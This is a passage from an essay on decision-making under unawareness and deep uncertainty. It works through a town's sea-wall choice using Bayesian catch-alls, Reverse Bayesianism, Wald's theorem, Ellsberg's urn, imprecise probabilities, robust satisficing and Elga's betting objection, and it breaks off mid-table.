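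Legg and Hutter themselves describe a game in which players cannot learn of a danger in time to avoid it. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, so after a few rounds any intelligent player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer given what the player knew, which seems fair, but a player who gives it dies before they can revise their prior.

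In some settings, an optimiser can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite a class of environments in which no action makes any part of the world permanently unreachable. An agent that plans far enough ahead in these environments ends up acting almost perfectly from any prior that gives each of them some weight. In other environments, a designer can overcome a dogmatic prior by making the agent explore more than it calculates is best. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent and proved that its average performance eventually approaches the best available from wherever it has ended up, whichever machine defines its prior. However, the agent explores by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it may end up in a trap with very low rewards and no way out.

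## Whether a wide enough prior can cover what nobody has imagined

AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, can go badly wrong because of its prior but never because of its reasoning. Someone who thinks optimisation is enough may find this encouraging, since it suggests that an agent with a prior wide enough to leave room for what nobody has imagined should choose as well as anyone can. The argument for this view has three premises.

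1. A probability can express any kind of ignorance. An agent that suspects its list of states is incomplete can add a catch-all, a state called "something else", and give it a probability.
2. Updating takes care of surprises. When something unexpected happens, the agent revises its probabilities and calculates again.
3. No other method does better. The statistician Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that, under certain conditions, expected-value maximisers with different priors can between them match or beat every other way of deciding. Any decision rule that no other rule beats is optimal, or nearly so, for some prior.

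If the premises are true, a wise person is just an optimiser with a good prior. This argument improves on Savage's because it allows for an incomplete list of states. It also compares rules by their results, without relying on axioms about preferences.

### A column for "something else"

The climatologist who advises the imaginary town gives mild, moderate and severe seas probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and recommends the staged wall. Suppose she reserves 20 per cent for "something else" and scales the other three down to 32, 32 and 16 per cent.

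Her 20 per cent would be a sensible estimate if twenty of the last hundred towns to build a sea wall had run into trouble that their planners had not listed. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out that people learn which situations are likely to surprise them, such as those that are unusually complicated or involve new technology. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes a decision-maker who samples objects, some of a kind never seen before. This person can estimate how likely the next object is to be of a new kind, and may revise that estimate even when a familiar one turns up.

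Estimating costs for the new column is harder. If the unlisted threat would cost the same behind every wall, the staged wall still has the lowest expected cost. But the threat might be a wave from an undersea landslide, which would cost 250 million with the low wall, 200 million with the staged one and 80 million with the high one. The high wall would then have the lowest expected cost, at 80 million against 86.4 million for the staged wall. A threat that high walls make worse could favour the low one. The probability of "something else" is 20 per cent in every case, and the climatologist can't tell which case applies without knowing what she has left out.

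She might assume equal costs because she has no reason to expect anything else. That is a fair default, but it means the extra column has no effect on her choice. Records of earlier surprises could give her a better estimate, if enough towns had built each kind of wall. They would be little help with a kind of project nobody had tried.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is more pessimistic about people who try to do the most good for everyone. He defines a version of expected value that includes possibilities an agent has not conceived of, and argues that nobody's intuitions are precise enough to compare strategies by it. This is plausible for the total consequences of an act over centuries, but less so for a sea wall, where the town can list many of the effects it cares about and has some experience of the rest.

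The meaning of "something else" is also unclear. If it covers every possibility the climatologist has not listed, she needs some grasp of the set of all possibilities so that she can subtract her list from it. Steele and Stefánsson, who credit the philosopher Alan Hájek with this way of putting the problem, doubt that anyone has such a grasp. They accept a more modest catch-all for possibilities that a person thinks she may have missed and might be able to fill in later.

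Even a modest catch-all is awkward to update. Suppose cellars in the town start to flood in calm weather, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening under each of the three kinds of sea. To apply Bayes' rule, the climatologist must also say how likely this flooding is if "something else" is true. If she says 5 per cent, the probability of "something else" falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If she says 80 per cent, it rises to 67 per cent. She has no good way to choose between these answers until someone suggests what "something else" might be.

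### Rain behind the wall

Eventually a drainage engineer points out that a sea wall also traps rainwater, and that a higher wall makes the flood behind it worse. The climatologist adds a fourth state to her table and, after some thought, gives it a probability of 20 per cent. Costs in the table are in millions.

| | Mild seas | Moderate seas | Severe seas | Trapped rain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
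| Probability before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | none | |
| Probability after | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | |
| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 200 | 90 | 68, then 72.4 |
| Staged wall | 30 | 60 | 110 | 140 | 58, then 74.4 |
| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 | 300 | 80, then 124 |

The best choice changes from the staged wall to the low one. If the climatologist had no catch-all, she could not have reached this conclusion by Bayes' rule. The rule only moves probability among states already on the list, and she had divided all of it among three kinds of sea. She had not assigned trapped rain any probability, even zero, because she had not thought of it.

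In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed the rule she followed. When people discover a new possibility, they take probability from all the old ones in proportion, which keeps the ratios between them the same. Mild seas were twice as likely as severe seas before the engineer's visit, and they still are. The rule is called "reverse" because in ordinary updating, evidence rules out some states and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion. If a survey later proved that rain could not collect behind any of the walls, the climatologist would remove the fourth column, divide the other probabilities by 0.8 and return to 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

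Karni and Vierø build the list of states from the acts and consequences a person knows about, rather than taking it as given. They define a state as a full account of which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the original four states splits in two. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might drown, turn back, lose some ships or reach India, but could not have included the discovery of a new continent.

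Karni and Vierø also consider links that people wrongly regard as impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the water and the disease, but it did not occur to them that the water was helping to spread the disease. When people discover a link like this, Karni and Vierø again have them take probability from the old states in proportion to how much each state had.

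This is a sensible way to preserve some of what one believed before a surprise, but it settles only the ratios among the old states, not how much probability the new one should get. The low wall is better than the staged wall only if trapped rain has a probability of more than one in six, so the town should still build the staged wall at 15 per cent but not at 20 per cent. A climatologist who had kept 20 per cent for "something else" would have much the same problem. She could treat the engineer's remark as ordinary evidence and move part of the 20 per cent to trapped rain, but she would still have to decide how much.

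### When the old ratios should change

Sometimes the ratios should not stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a case devised by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A spectator at the toss of a fair ten-pence coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he gives heads and the lion 50 per cent each. He then learns that a few of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If he gives Stonehenge 10 per cent and keeps heads and the lion equally likely, each falls to 45 per cent, and he is treating the coin as biased although he has learned nothing about its fairness. He should instead take the whole 10 per cent from the lion, leaving heads at 50 per cent and the lion at 40.

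In another of their cases, a man's partner says she will be working late, but that evening he sees her enter his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning his birthday party, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to an innocent friendship than he did before, though he had considered both possibilities from the start.

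Similarly, the engineer's remark might lead the town's climatologist to recheck rainfall records she had always had but never thought relevant. If they show that large storms are more common than she had assumed, she should raise the probability of severe seas too. With probabilities of 28, 28, 24 and 20 per cent, the staged wall is again the best choice, at 79.6 million against 85.6 million for the low wall.

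Supporters of the proportional rule can say that in such cases the person first becomes aware of something, keeping the old ratios, and then learns from it in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a model that combines the two steps and treats the rule as the special case in which the second step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson find it artificial to separate the steps, because nothing happens between them that could explain the second. They conclude that people should expect the ratio between two old possibilities to hold only if the new one has no bearing on the comparison. They admit that this is close to being true by definition.

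It makes little difference to the climatologist who is right. Under either model, she has to judge for herself whether trapped rain is any evidence about severe seas. She may also need to consider who told her about the rain. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that one player in a game may reveal a new possibility to another for strategic reasons. If the drainage engineer also sells pumps, the council should consider why he mentioned this danger and not others.

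### Consistent at every moment

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends the proportional rule. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, he argues that unawareness requires only trivial revisions to the standard theory's norms for an agent's beliefs and preferences at any one time. On his view, the climatologist should have consistent probabilities for the states she knows about and prefer the act with the best expected value. After the engineer's visit, she should do the same with a longer list of states.

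Steele and Stefánsson criticise the proportional rule, but they accept some of this. They also require probabilities to be consistent at every moment, and they think expected utility can accommodate a fear of the unknown. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on close to the necessary scale. A government might find that spraying has a positive expected utility across all the outcomes it can list, and still refuse because of what may be missing from the list. Refusing still maximises expected utility if the government gives the catch-all a bad enough value for spraying.

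An optimiser should welcome this result. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that observers can learn what value an agent gives to the catch-all by comparing its overall preferences with its preferences over the outcomes it can list. In a later model by Karni and Vierø (2016), choices reveal a utility for consequences that nobody can yet imagine and that may not exist. But like Friedman and Zeckhauser's urns, these methods can elicit a number from a person without giving it any basis. One value for the catch-all would justify spraying and another would justify refusing, so the calculation is of little use to an undecided government.

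An agent can also be consistent at every moment and still act foolishly over time. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who experiments to find out what causes what. In the basic version, surprising results may force her to abandon her beliefs repeatedly. Each time, she adopts a new set of possible models and is certain that it includes the true one, despite her earlier mistakes. This certainty affects how much she values further experiments. She cannot correct the fault by giving a little probability to the missing models, because she doesn't know what they are. The paper's remedy is a second kind of agent, who is still unaware of the missing models but knows that she is unaware.

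Steele and Stefánsson compare such an agent to a driver who cannot see the potholes ahead but can drive defensively. They propose one requirement for people who expect to become more aware. Suppose the council predicts that a year of consultation will leave its probability for severe seas at either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal chances, whatever new possibilities come up. Its probability today should be the average, 20 per cent. They defend this with a version of the Dutch book argument. The requirement is reasonable if the council expects to become better informed without losing its judgement, but it allows any predictions, so even a council that is sure it will learn nothing can satisfy it.

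### Rules that no other rule beats

Wald's theorem concerns how well decision rules perform, however people arrive at them, so it might seem to avoid these difficulties. A decision rule specifies what to do for each possible piece of evidence. Its risk in a given state is the average loss it would bring if that state were true. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. With a finite list of states and finite losses, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior.

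*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes the geometry behind this result. Suppose seas can only be mild or severe, and plot each wall on a graph with its cost in mild seas on the horizontal axis and its cost in severe seas on the vertical axis. The low wall is at (10, 200), the staged wall at (30, 110) and the high wall at (80, 80). Tossing a coin between two walls has an average cost halfway along the line that joins them, so the walls and all the random choices among them fill a triangle. The admissible choices lie along its lower left edge. For any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the triangle there without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the odds of mild against severe seas for which that point is the best choice. The staged wall has the lowest expected cost when the probability of mild seas is between 37.5 and about 82 per cent. The low wall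 is best above that range and the high wall below it.

The result depends on allowing random choices. A fourth wall that cost 55 million in mild seas and 100 million in severe ones would beat each of the other three in one kind of sea, but no prior would make it the best choice. A coin toss between the staged and high walls would dominate it, costing an average of 55 million in mild seas and 95 million in severe ones.

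When there are infinitely many states, the theorem needs more conditions. In the version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021), the states must form a compact set, which roughly means that they do not run off to infinity or approach a limit missing from the set. A rule's risk must change without jumps from one state to its neighbours, and the collection of achievable risks must include its own lower boundary. Without compactness, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains, some admissible rules are generally not optimal for any prior. Wald dealt with this by also counting rules that come as close to optimal as anyone likes, given a suitable prior, which is why the premise has to say "or nearly so".

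The town's problem satisfies these technical conditions. But the theorem is of limited use to the council, which already knew that each of the three walls is optimal for some prior. Being optimal for some prior is also a weak standard, since AIXI meets it for its dogmatic prior when it never leaves its room. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that an option can meet this standard and still be inadmissible. For example, an adviser who is certain of mild seas would be indifferent between the low wall and a shoddy one that cost the same in mild seas and 50 million more in severe ones.

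The theorem also takes the states and the losses as given. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) sketches a proof that treats the decision as a game against an opponent who chooses the state, but only from the list. Suppose that, before anyone mentioned rain, a builder had offered to put gates in the low wall for an extra 5 million, making its costs 15, 65 and 205 million. The plain low wall is cheaper in every sea, so the council could reject the gates without estimating any probabilities. But if the gates let rainwater out and limit the cost of trapped rain to 20 million, the gated wall has an expected cost of 62.4 million, 10 million less than the plain one. The theorem is true of both tables, but applying it to the table without rain would have led the council to discard its best wall.

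A councillor who insisted on the gates because she distrusted the table would have been right. An optimiser can correctly reply that her choice was optimal under a prior that gives some probability to trapped rain, but nobody could have written down that prior until the engineer spoke.

### More time to think

*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a post on an online forum, argues that people often know the relevant facts but have not had time to work out what follows from them. If that is all unawareness is, an agent can keep deliberating until the chance that it has missed something is as small as it likes, and can treat any remaining doubt as ordinary uncertainty. The post notes that AI researchers have studied this kind of unawareness closely, for example in chess engines.

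This fits trapped rain well, because everybody in the town knew that rain falls and that walls hold back water, and a faster or more patient thinker would have put the two together. Steele and Stefánsson themselves define unawareness broadly enough to include a lapse of attention. Other cases fit badly. Europeans in 1490 knew about venereal disease, but they could not have learned about syphilis by deliberating, however long they spent. Karni and Vierø list syphilis among the discoveries that followed Columbus's voyage.

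A chess engine also has an advantage over the town, because the rules of chess determine every position that can arise. Its designers know what a complete search would cover, even though no machine can finish one. The town has no such rules, so it would have to use its record of past surprises to estimate the chance that it has missed something, as the climatologist did when she chose a probability for her catch-all.

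An agent can also discover missing states by running into them. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models a machine that learns by trial and error and begins with an incomplete list of states. When an action takes it to a state not on the list, it adds the state and continues. This is reasonable in the model, where the machine makes many attempts from the same starting point. A town using this method would learn about trapped rain only during the flood, after it had built the wall. The machine also has a fixed set of actions, so although it can discover new dangers, it can't invent new responses to them, such as gates.

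### Choosing by story

Some psychologists think that people facing radical uncertainty do not use probabilities at all. In 2023 Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett set out conviction narrative theory, which holds that people look for a story that explains what they know and feels right, use it to imagine what an action would lead to, and choose according to how that imagined future makes them feel. In this theory, people also pick up stories from others and use them to persuade. A council might settle on the story that the sea is rising and that towns which hesitate are lost. Its members picture the town safe behind the high wall, feel relieved and vote to build it.

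This is a believable account of how people decide, and the three drew on experiments, interviews and economic data to support it, but it doesn't settle whether people should decide this way. *The wisdom in the story* (2023), one of 27 commentaries on the theory, agrees that people need stories to make sense of uncertainty and calls making sense of it the hallmark of wisdom. But it asks whether radical uncertainty might itself be a story. That warning is useful because a council that likes to think of its problem as unprecedented may not check the tide records.

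Another of the commentaries, *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, denies that incomplete lists are a reason to prefer stories to probabilities. This seems right. A council with a story about the rising sea has overlooked the rain just as the climatologist has, and it is less likely to notice the omission if the story feels complete. The climatologist's table at least shows which states she considered, so others can see what is missing. A council that is sure of its story may also see no need for the staged wall, which is attractive partly because it suits people who expect to change their minds.

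Stories may still be a good way to find states. Someone who imagines a storm street by street, following the water downhill to the inside of the wall, could discover the problem before the drainage engineer arrives. She could then add a column for it to the table and calculate as before.

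## Choosing without a single set of probabilities

When the climatologist adds a column for trapped rain, she has to give it a single probability. If her evidence does not support one, some decision theorists would tell her not to assign one. They would represent her beliefs in another way, or give her a rule for choosing that needs no probabilities. Much of their case starts from a pair of choices that many people make in a way no prior can explain.

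### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100, as in the version on the economics website Econport. The table shows what four bets pay, in dollars.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
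| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know that thirty balls are red but don't know how many are black. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that sixty balls are black or yellow.

Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. An optimiser who prefers red to black must think r > b. One who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both. A dislike of risk does not explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning matters. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball gives the same result for both bets in each pair.

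Friedman and Zeckhauser's method of finding a person's probabilities gives odd results here. If this person compared a bet on black with bets on urns whose contents she knows, her choices would imply a probability below one third. The same would be true for yellow, yet her choices would imply a probability of exactly two thirds for "black or yellow".

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described such people's behaviour as deliberate and orderly rather than confused, though nobody can infer even approximate probabilities from it. He suggested that they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst.

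It is not clear how common the pattern is. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used a similar urn to look for the point at which people become indifferent between the known and unknown colours. They found that dislike of the unknown odds was only a secondary influence. Even if everyone chose this way, it could still be a mistake.

An optimiser has a good argument that it is a mistake to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black while also preferring a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose someone with these preferences makes both choices, and the same ball settles both bets. Her two preferred bets together pay $100 whatever the colour, and so do the two she rejects. If she gives up a dollar each time to get the bet she prefers, she spends two dollars to swap one certain $100 for another. She can reply that if she had known about both choices,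 she would have considered them together and kept her money. That seems fair, but it means that she can't always treat each choice separately.

### Beliefs without exact numbers

One way to make sense of Ellsberg's choices is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Theorists call such sets imprecise probabilities. The set for the urn could include every assignment that gives red one third and black anything from zero to two thirds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, researchers use such models in statistics, psychology, philosophy and behavioural economics.

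In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would never have imprecise probabilities, but he explains their appeal well. He imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems silly to give a single probability that the next object will be toothpaste, whether 18, 54 or 91 per cent, and more natural to give a wide range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

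The idea, as Elga stresses, does not depend on people's limited brainpower. Someone with the same evidence and any amount of computing power would still seem to go wrong by settling on an exact probability. If that is correct, unlimited intelligence would not give the town a single prior.

The council's set might reasonably include the engineer's probabilities, the climatologist's, and every weighted average of the two. Its probability for mild seas would then run from 40 to 60 per cent, and its probability for severe seas from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected cost would be between 44 and 68 million for the low wall, between 47 and 58 million for the staged wall, and exactly 80 million for the high wall.

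Philosophers sometimes describe such a set as a committee whose members each hold one of the assignments. The committee has opinions about every wall, but it still needs a rule for reaching a decision.

### Five rules and three walls

Under the simplest rule, the council ignores the committee and picks the option whose worst possible cost is lowest. The high wall never costs more than 80 million, and either of the others could cost over 100 million, so the council builds the high wall. It would do so even if severe seas came once in ten thousand years. The rule is hard to defend when a town has good records, and only somewhat easier to defend when it has none.

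A second rule compares each wall with the best choice the town could have made. Regret is the difference between a wall's cost and the cost of the cheapest wall under the same sea conditions.

| Regret, in millions | Mild seas | Moderate seas | Severe seas | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Staged wall | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| High wall | 70 | 20 | 0 | 70 |

The staged wall has the smallest maximum regret. It is never far from the best choice, although it is the cheapest only in moderate seas, where it ties with the low wall.

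Other rules use the set of priors. A permissive rule allows any act that has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set. The town may build the low wall, which is best under the engineer's prior, or the staged wall, which is best under the climatologist's, but not the high wall. A strict rule allows an act only if it is best under every prior. No wall meets that condition, so the strict rule leaves the council with no permitted option.

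A fifth rule is to choose the act with the best worst-case expectation. The council finds each wall's maximum expected cost across the set and builds the staged wall, whose maximum of 58 million is the lowest. The same rule explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment. The worst-case expected value is about $33 for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, because there may be no black balls. It is about $67 for "black or yellow" and about $33 for "red or yellow".

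Mogensen and Thorstad think most of these rules give too much weight to a few of the priors. One eccentric prior is enough to permit an act under the permissive rule, or to rule one out under the strict rule. The fifth rule judges each act only by the prior that gives it the lowest expected value. A policy that does well under nearly all the moderate priors can therefore lose to one that does slightly better under the most extreme.

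None of the rules protects the town against a possibility missing from the table. Once the council adds trapped rain to the table, the high wall's worst cost goes from the lowest to the highest, at 300 million. The fifth rule's recommendation can also change. If trapped rain could have any probability up to 20 per cent, the low wall's highest expected cost is slightly below the staged wall's.

### A climate policy in many futures

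Policy analysts face much larger problems than one that fits in a three-column table. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making for problems where nobody trusts any one forecast. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions, then look for policies that do reasonably well in most of the runs.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method using a study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000), who examined whether governments should supplement a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

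1. Robalino and Lempert built a model of an economy in which many different people and firms decide how to use energy. Those decisions affect the economy and the policies, which then affect later decisions.
2. They chose three policies to compare, which were a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to limit the model's inputs. Some had a well-established value, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, at 280 parts per million. For others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth, they could only give a range.
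4. The possible combinations of inputs were far too many to test, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that could stand in for the rest.
5. They identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, let those vary, and fixed the others at their averages.
6. They calculated each policy's regret in each of the resulting futures and looked for policies whose regret stayed low.

The combined policy could outperform the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies became more productive as their use spread or people could learn about a technology by adopting it.

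Robalino and Lempert still used probabilities. They worked out which policy is better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

In the last step of the method, analysts search the full range of inputs for cases where the recommended policy does badly. If they find any, they can revise the policy and start again.

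### Building the table

In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher Casey Helgeson argues that revising the problem in this way is the main contribution of such methods. Helgeson divides a decision into structuring, which means listing the acts and dividing up the possible states, and choosing. The worst-case and regret rules, and the rules for sets of priors, relax the requirements on an agent's beliefs, but they all start from a finished table of acts and states. Helgeson suggests that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in making the table.

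One of Helgeson's examples concerns the reservoirs that supply Boston. The study he describes started with the existing reservoirs and a target, a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any year, rather than with a detailed climate forecast to which policies would then be fitted. It calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss the target. This divided the possible climates into two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then only have to address the question that matters to the planners, which is which of the two states to expect.

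With more inputs, a computer can help to draw the boundaries. Researchers studying water supply in southern California tested a plan against 500 combinations of 16 uncertain inputs. They counted the plan as a failure wherever one of 23 alternatives beat it by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched for simple descriptions of the failures and found two groups of combinations, defined by only three of the inputs, that contained 75 per cent of the failures. The plan built too much supply in the first group, which the researchers named "Soft Landing", and too little in the second, "Rapid Growth".

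Simple descriptions are less accurate. The plan did well enough in about two fifths of the cases inside those groups, and a quarter of its failures lay outside them. The researchers accepted this because people can think about two scenarios more easily than about sixteen dimensions.

The same literature includes advice on inventing options, about which decision theory offers little. In a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, analysts started with a basic proposal that included a new runway and asked what could go wrong. More noise was certain, so they added insulation and compensation for residents. The Dutch airline KLM might move its main base to Paris, so they proposed attracting other carriers. They also chose warning signs and decided in advance how to respond to them. For example, if aircraft emissions rose by more than 10 per cent, the airport would charge dirtier planes more to land.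 The town could likewise decide now what measurements would lead it to build its staged wall higher.

This is good advice, and some of it deals with unawareness directly. Lempert and his colleagues encourage people to suggest new strategies and new futures during the analysis, because they think nobody can know at the start which factors will matter. But the computer explores only the inputs someone has put into the model. If the model of the town left out rain, thousands of simulations would just confirm that the high wall is safe.

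Mogensen and Thorstad mention, but do not endorse, the idea that acts which do well in every future people have thought of are also more likely to avoid disaster in futures they haven't thought of. The high wall is a counterexample, since its cost is the same in all three kinds of sea but it is by far the worst choice in trapped rain. The idea may still be true of acts that are robust because people can change them later.

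### Good enough in the widest range of cases

Most users of these methods also recommend choosing by robust satisficing. The agent decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the act that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Clifford Dacso, whose 2011 article Mogensen and Thorstad quote, defended this rule as an alternative to maximising utility when people do not know the probabilities or know them only roughly. In their view, someone who claims to be maximising expected utility without a basis for the probabilities may be deceiving himself.

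The philosopher John Broome gives roughly the opposite advice about climate policy. He accepts that the evidence does not fix the probabilities, but says governments should make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. However, the best policy under one guess may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well. Broome's method does not include a check for this, so a government would have to do one separately.

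Suppose the council decides that an expected cost of 60 million or less is good enough. The staged wall meets this standard under every prior in the council's set. The low wall meets it only under priors that give the engineer at least a third of the weight, and the high wall never does. The council should therefore build the staged wall.

But the answer depends on the standard. If the council demanded 45 million or less, the staged wall would always fail and the low wall would pass under the few priors closest to the engineer's. A rule meant to be cautious would then favour the riskiest wall. At 90 million, all three walls would always pass. The rule therefore works well only if the council judges sensibly what the town can afford.

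### Whether counting scenarios brings probabilities back

Under robust satisficing, people should prefer an act that is good enough in *more* cases, but counting cases looks a lot like treating them as equally likely, as some of the rule's founders recognised. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that an early version from 1972 gives the same answers as maximising expected utility with equal probabilities, if every acceptable outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0.

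Suppose the town counts trapped rain as a fourth state and regards any cost up to 100 million as acceptable. Both walls are acceptable in mild and moderate seas, the low wall also in trapped rain and the high wall also in severe seas, so they tie at three states out of four. If an engineer now divides severe seas into three kinds, the high wall is acceptable in five states out of six and the low wall in only three. Dividing trapped rain instead would favour the low wall. The choice therefore depends on how the states are divided, which is also the problem with Laplace's advice.

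Mogensen and Thorstad's defence is to count priors instead of states. Exactly one state will turn out to be true, so any weights on the states behave like probabilities. But if the evidence does not support a single prior, no prior in the set is the correct one, so a measure of how much of the set favours an act is not the probability of anything.

This reply is ingenious but only partly succeeds. As they concede, people who use these methods often say that the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a correct prior exists but nobody knows it. If so, weights on the priors are ordinary probabilities, and the council can use them to average the priors into one. Equal weights on all the mixtures of its advisers' opinions give 50, 35 and 15 per cent, the same figures Friedman and Zeckhauser would have recommended.

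Even if no prior is correct, someone has to decide how to space the priors before working out what share of them favour an option. If they are spaced evenly by the weight they give the engineer, the staged wall is best under about 77 per cent of them. If they are spaced evenly by the ratio of mild to severe seas, which runs from 2 to 6, it is best under 62.5 per cent. The staged wall is best under most of the priors either way, but in a closer case the choice of spacing could change which option is favoured.

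### Why not the most often best?

A council that cares about robustness could choose the act that is *best* under the largest share of priors, rather than settle for one that is "good enough". The management scholar Martin Starr proposed this rule in the 1960s.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing the priors to voters. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter picks one option. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent want only a tax, so the subsidy wins. If the ballot instead offers a generous subsidy and a modest one, the subsidy's supporters may split evenly, and the tax-only option wins with 40 per cent. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one subsidy would accept the other, so offering both does not make the tax-only option win.

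This argument is stronger when applied to choosing policies than to electing politicians. A party can persuade one of two similar candidates to withdraw, but an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as she likes, and it would be absurd for that to change the decision.

The argument also counts against measuring satisfaction by regret, as Lempert and his colleagues usually do, because regret depends on which other acts are available. The town's staged wall has the smallest maximum regret, 30 million, compared with 70 million for the high wall. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that would cost the town 150 million in mild or moderate seas but, after the payout, only 30 million in severe ones. The staged wall could now cost 80 million more than the best alternative, while the high wall's maximum regret is still 70 million. The contract's maximum regret is 140 million, so the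 council turns it down, but the offer still makes the council switch from the staged wall to the high one.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, such as a minimum income per person. They add that a fixed standard suits decisions about catastrophes. An uninhabitable earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but in that case no choice would have any regret in this sense. Lempert's side can reply that officials want to avoid decisions that look foolish afterwards, but this explains what officials do better than it justifies it.

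The case for "good enough" is still incomplete. Approval voting may be better than ordinary voting without being the best system, and Mogensen and Thorstad regard this possibility as the biggest obstacle to their argument. The question can't be settled by results yet, because the methods are recent and the decisions they are used for will take decades to show their effects. Existing studies mostly examine how decision-makers use the methods and what they think of them.

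### Two bets that cannot lose together

Elga objects to imprecise probabilities themselves. Suppose an agent's probability for some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone offers the agent two bets, one right after the other. The agent knows that both are coming, learns nothing new in between, and cares only about money.

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
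- **Bet B** wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Together the bets pay $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. An agent with a single probability never refuses both, because A is worth taking if H is less than 60 per cent likely, B is worth taking if H is more than 40 per cent likely, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. But the permissive rule allows an agent with the range to refuse A, since H could be 80 per cent likely, and then refuse B, since H could be 10 per cent likely. The agent can therefore turn down a certain $5 without breaking the rule.

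Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The agent could always act on the midpoint of its range, which is 45 per cent here, but then it might as well have a single probability. It could narrow its range to match what it has done, so that refusing A makes it more confident of rain. But then a person who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. Or the agent could plan to accept B if it refuses A. But the money at stake in B is the same whether or not A was offered, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

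Several philosophers replied that he had missed a better rule. Chandler argued in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that his argument did not establish its conclusion. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014) argued in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. One rule they had in mind maximises the worst-case expectation. Mahtani (2016) explains it in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, using the figures in this table.

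| Already decided | Choice about Bet B | Worst-case expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted A | Accept B | $5 |
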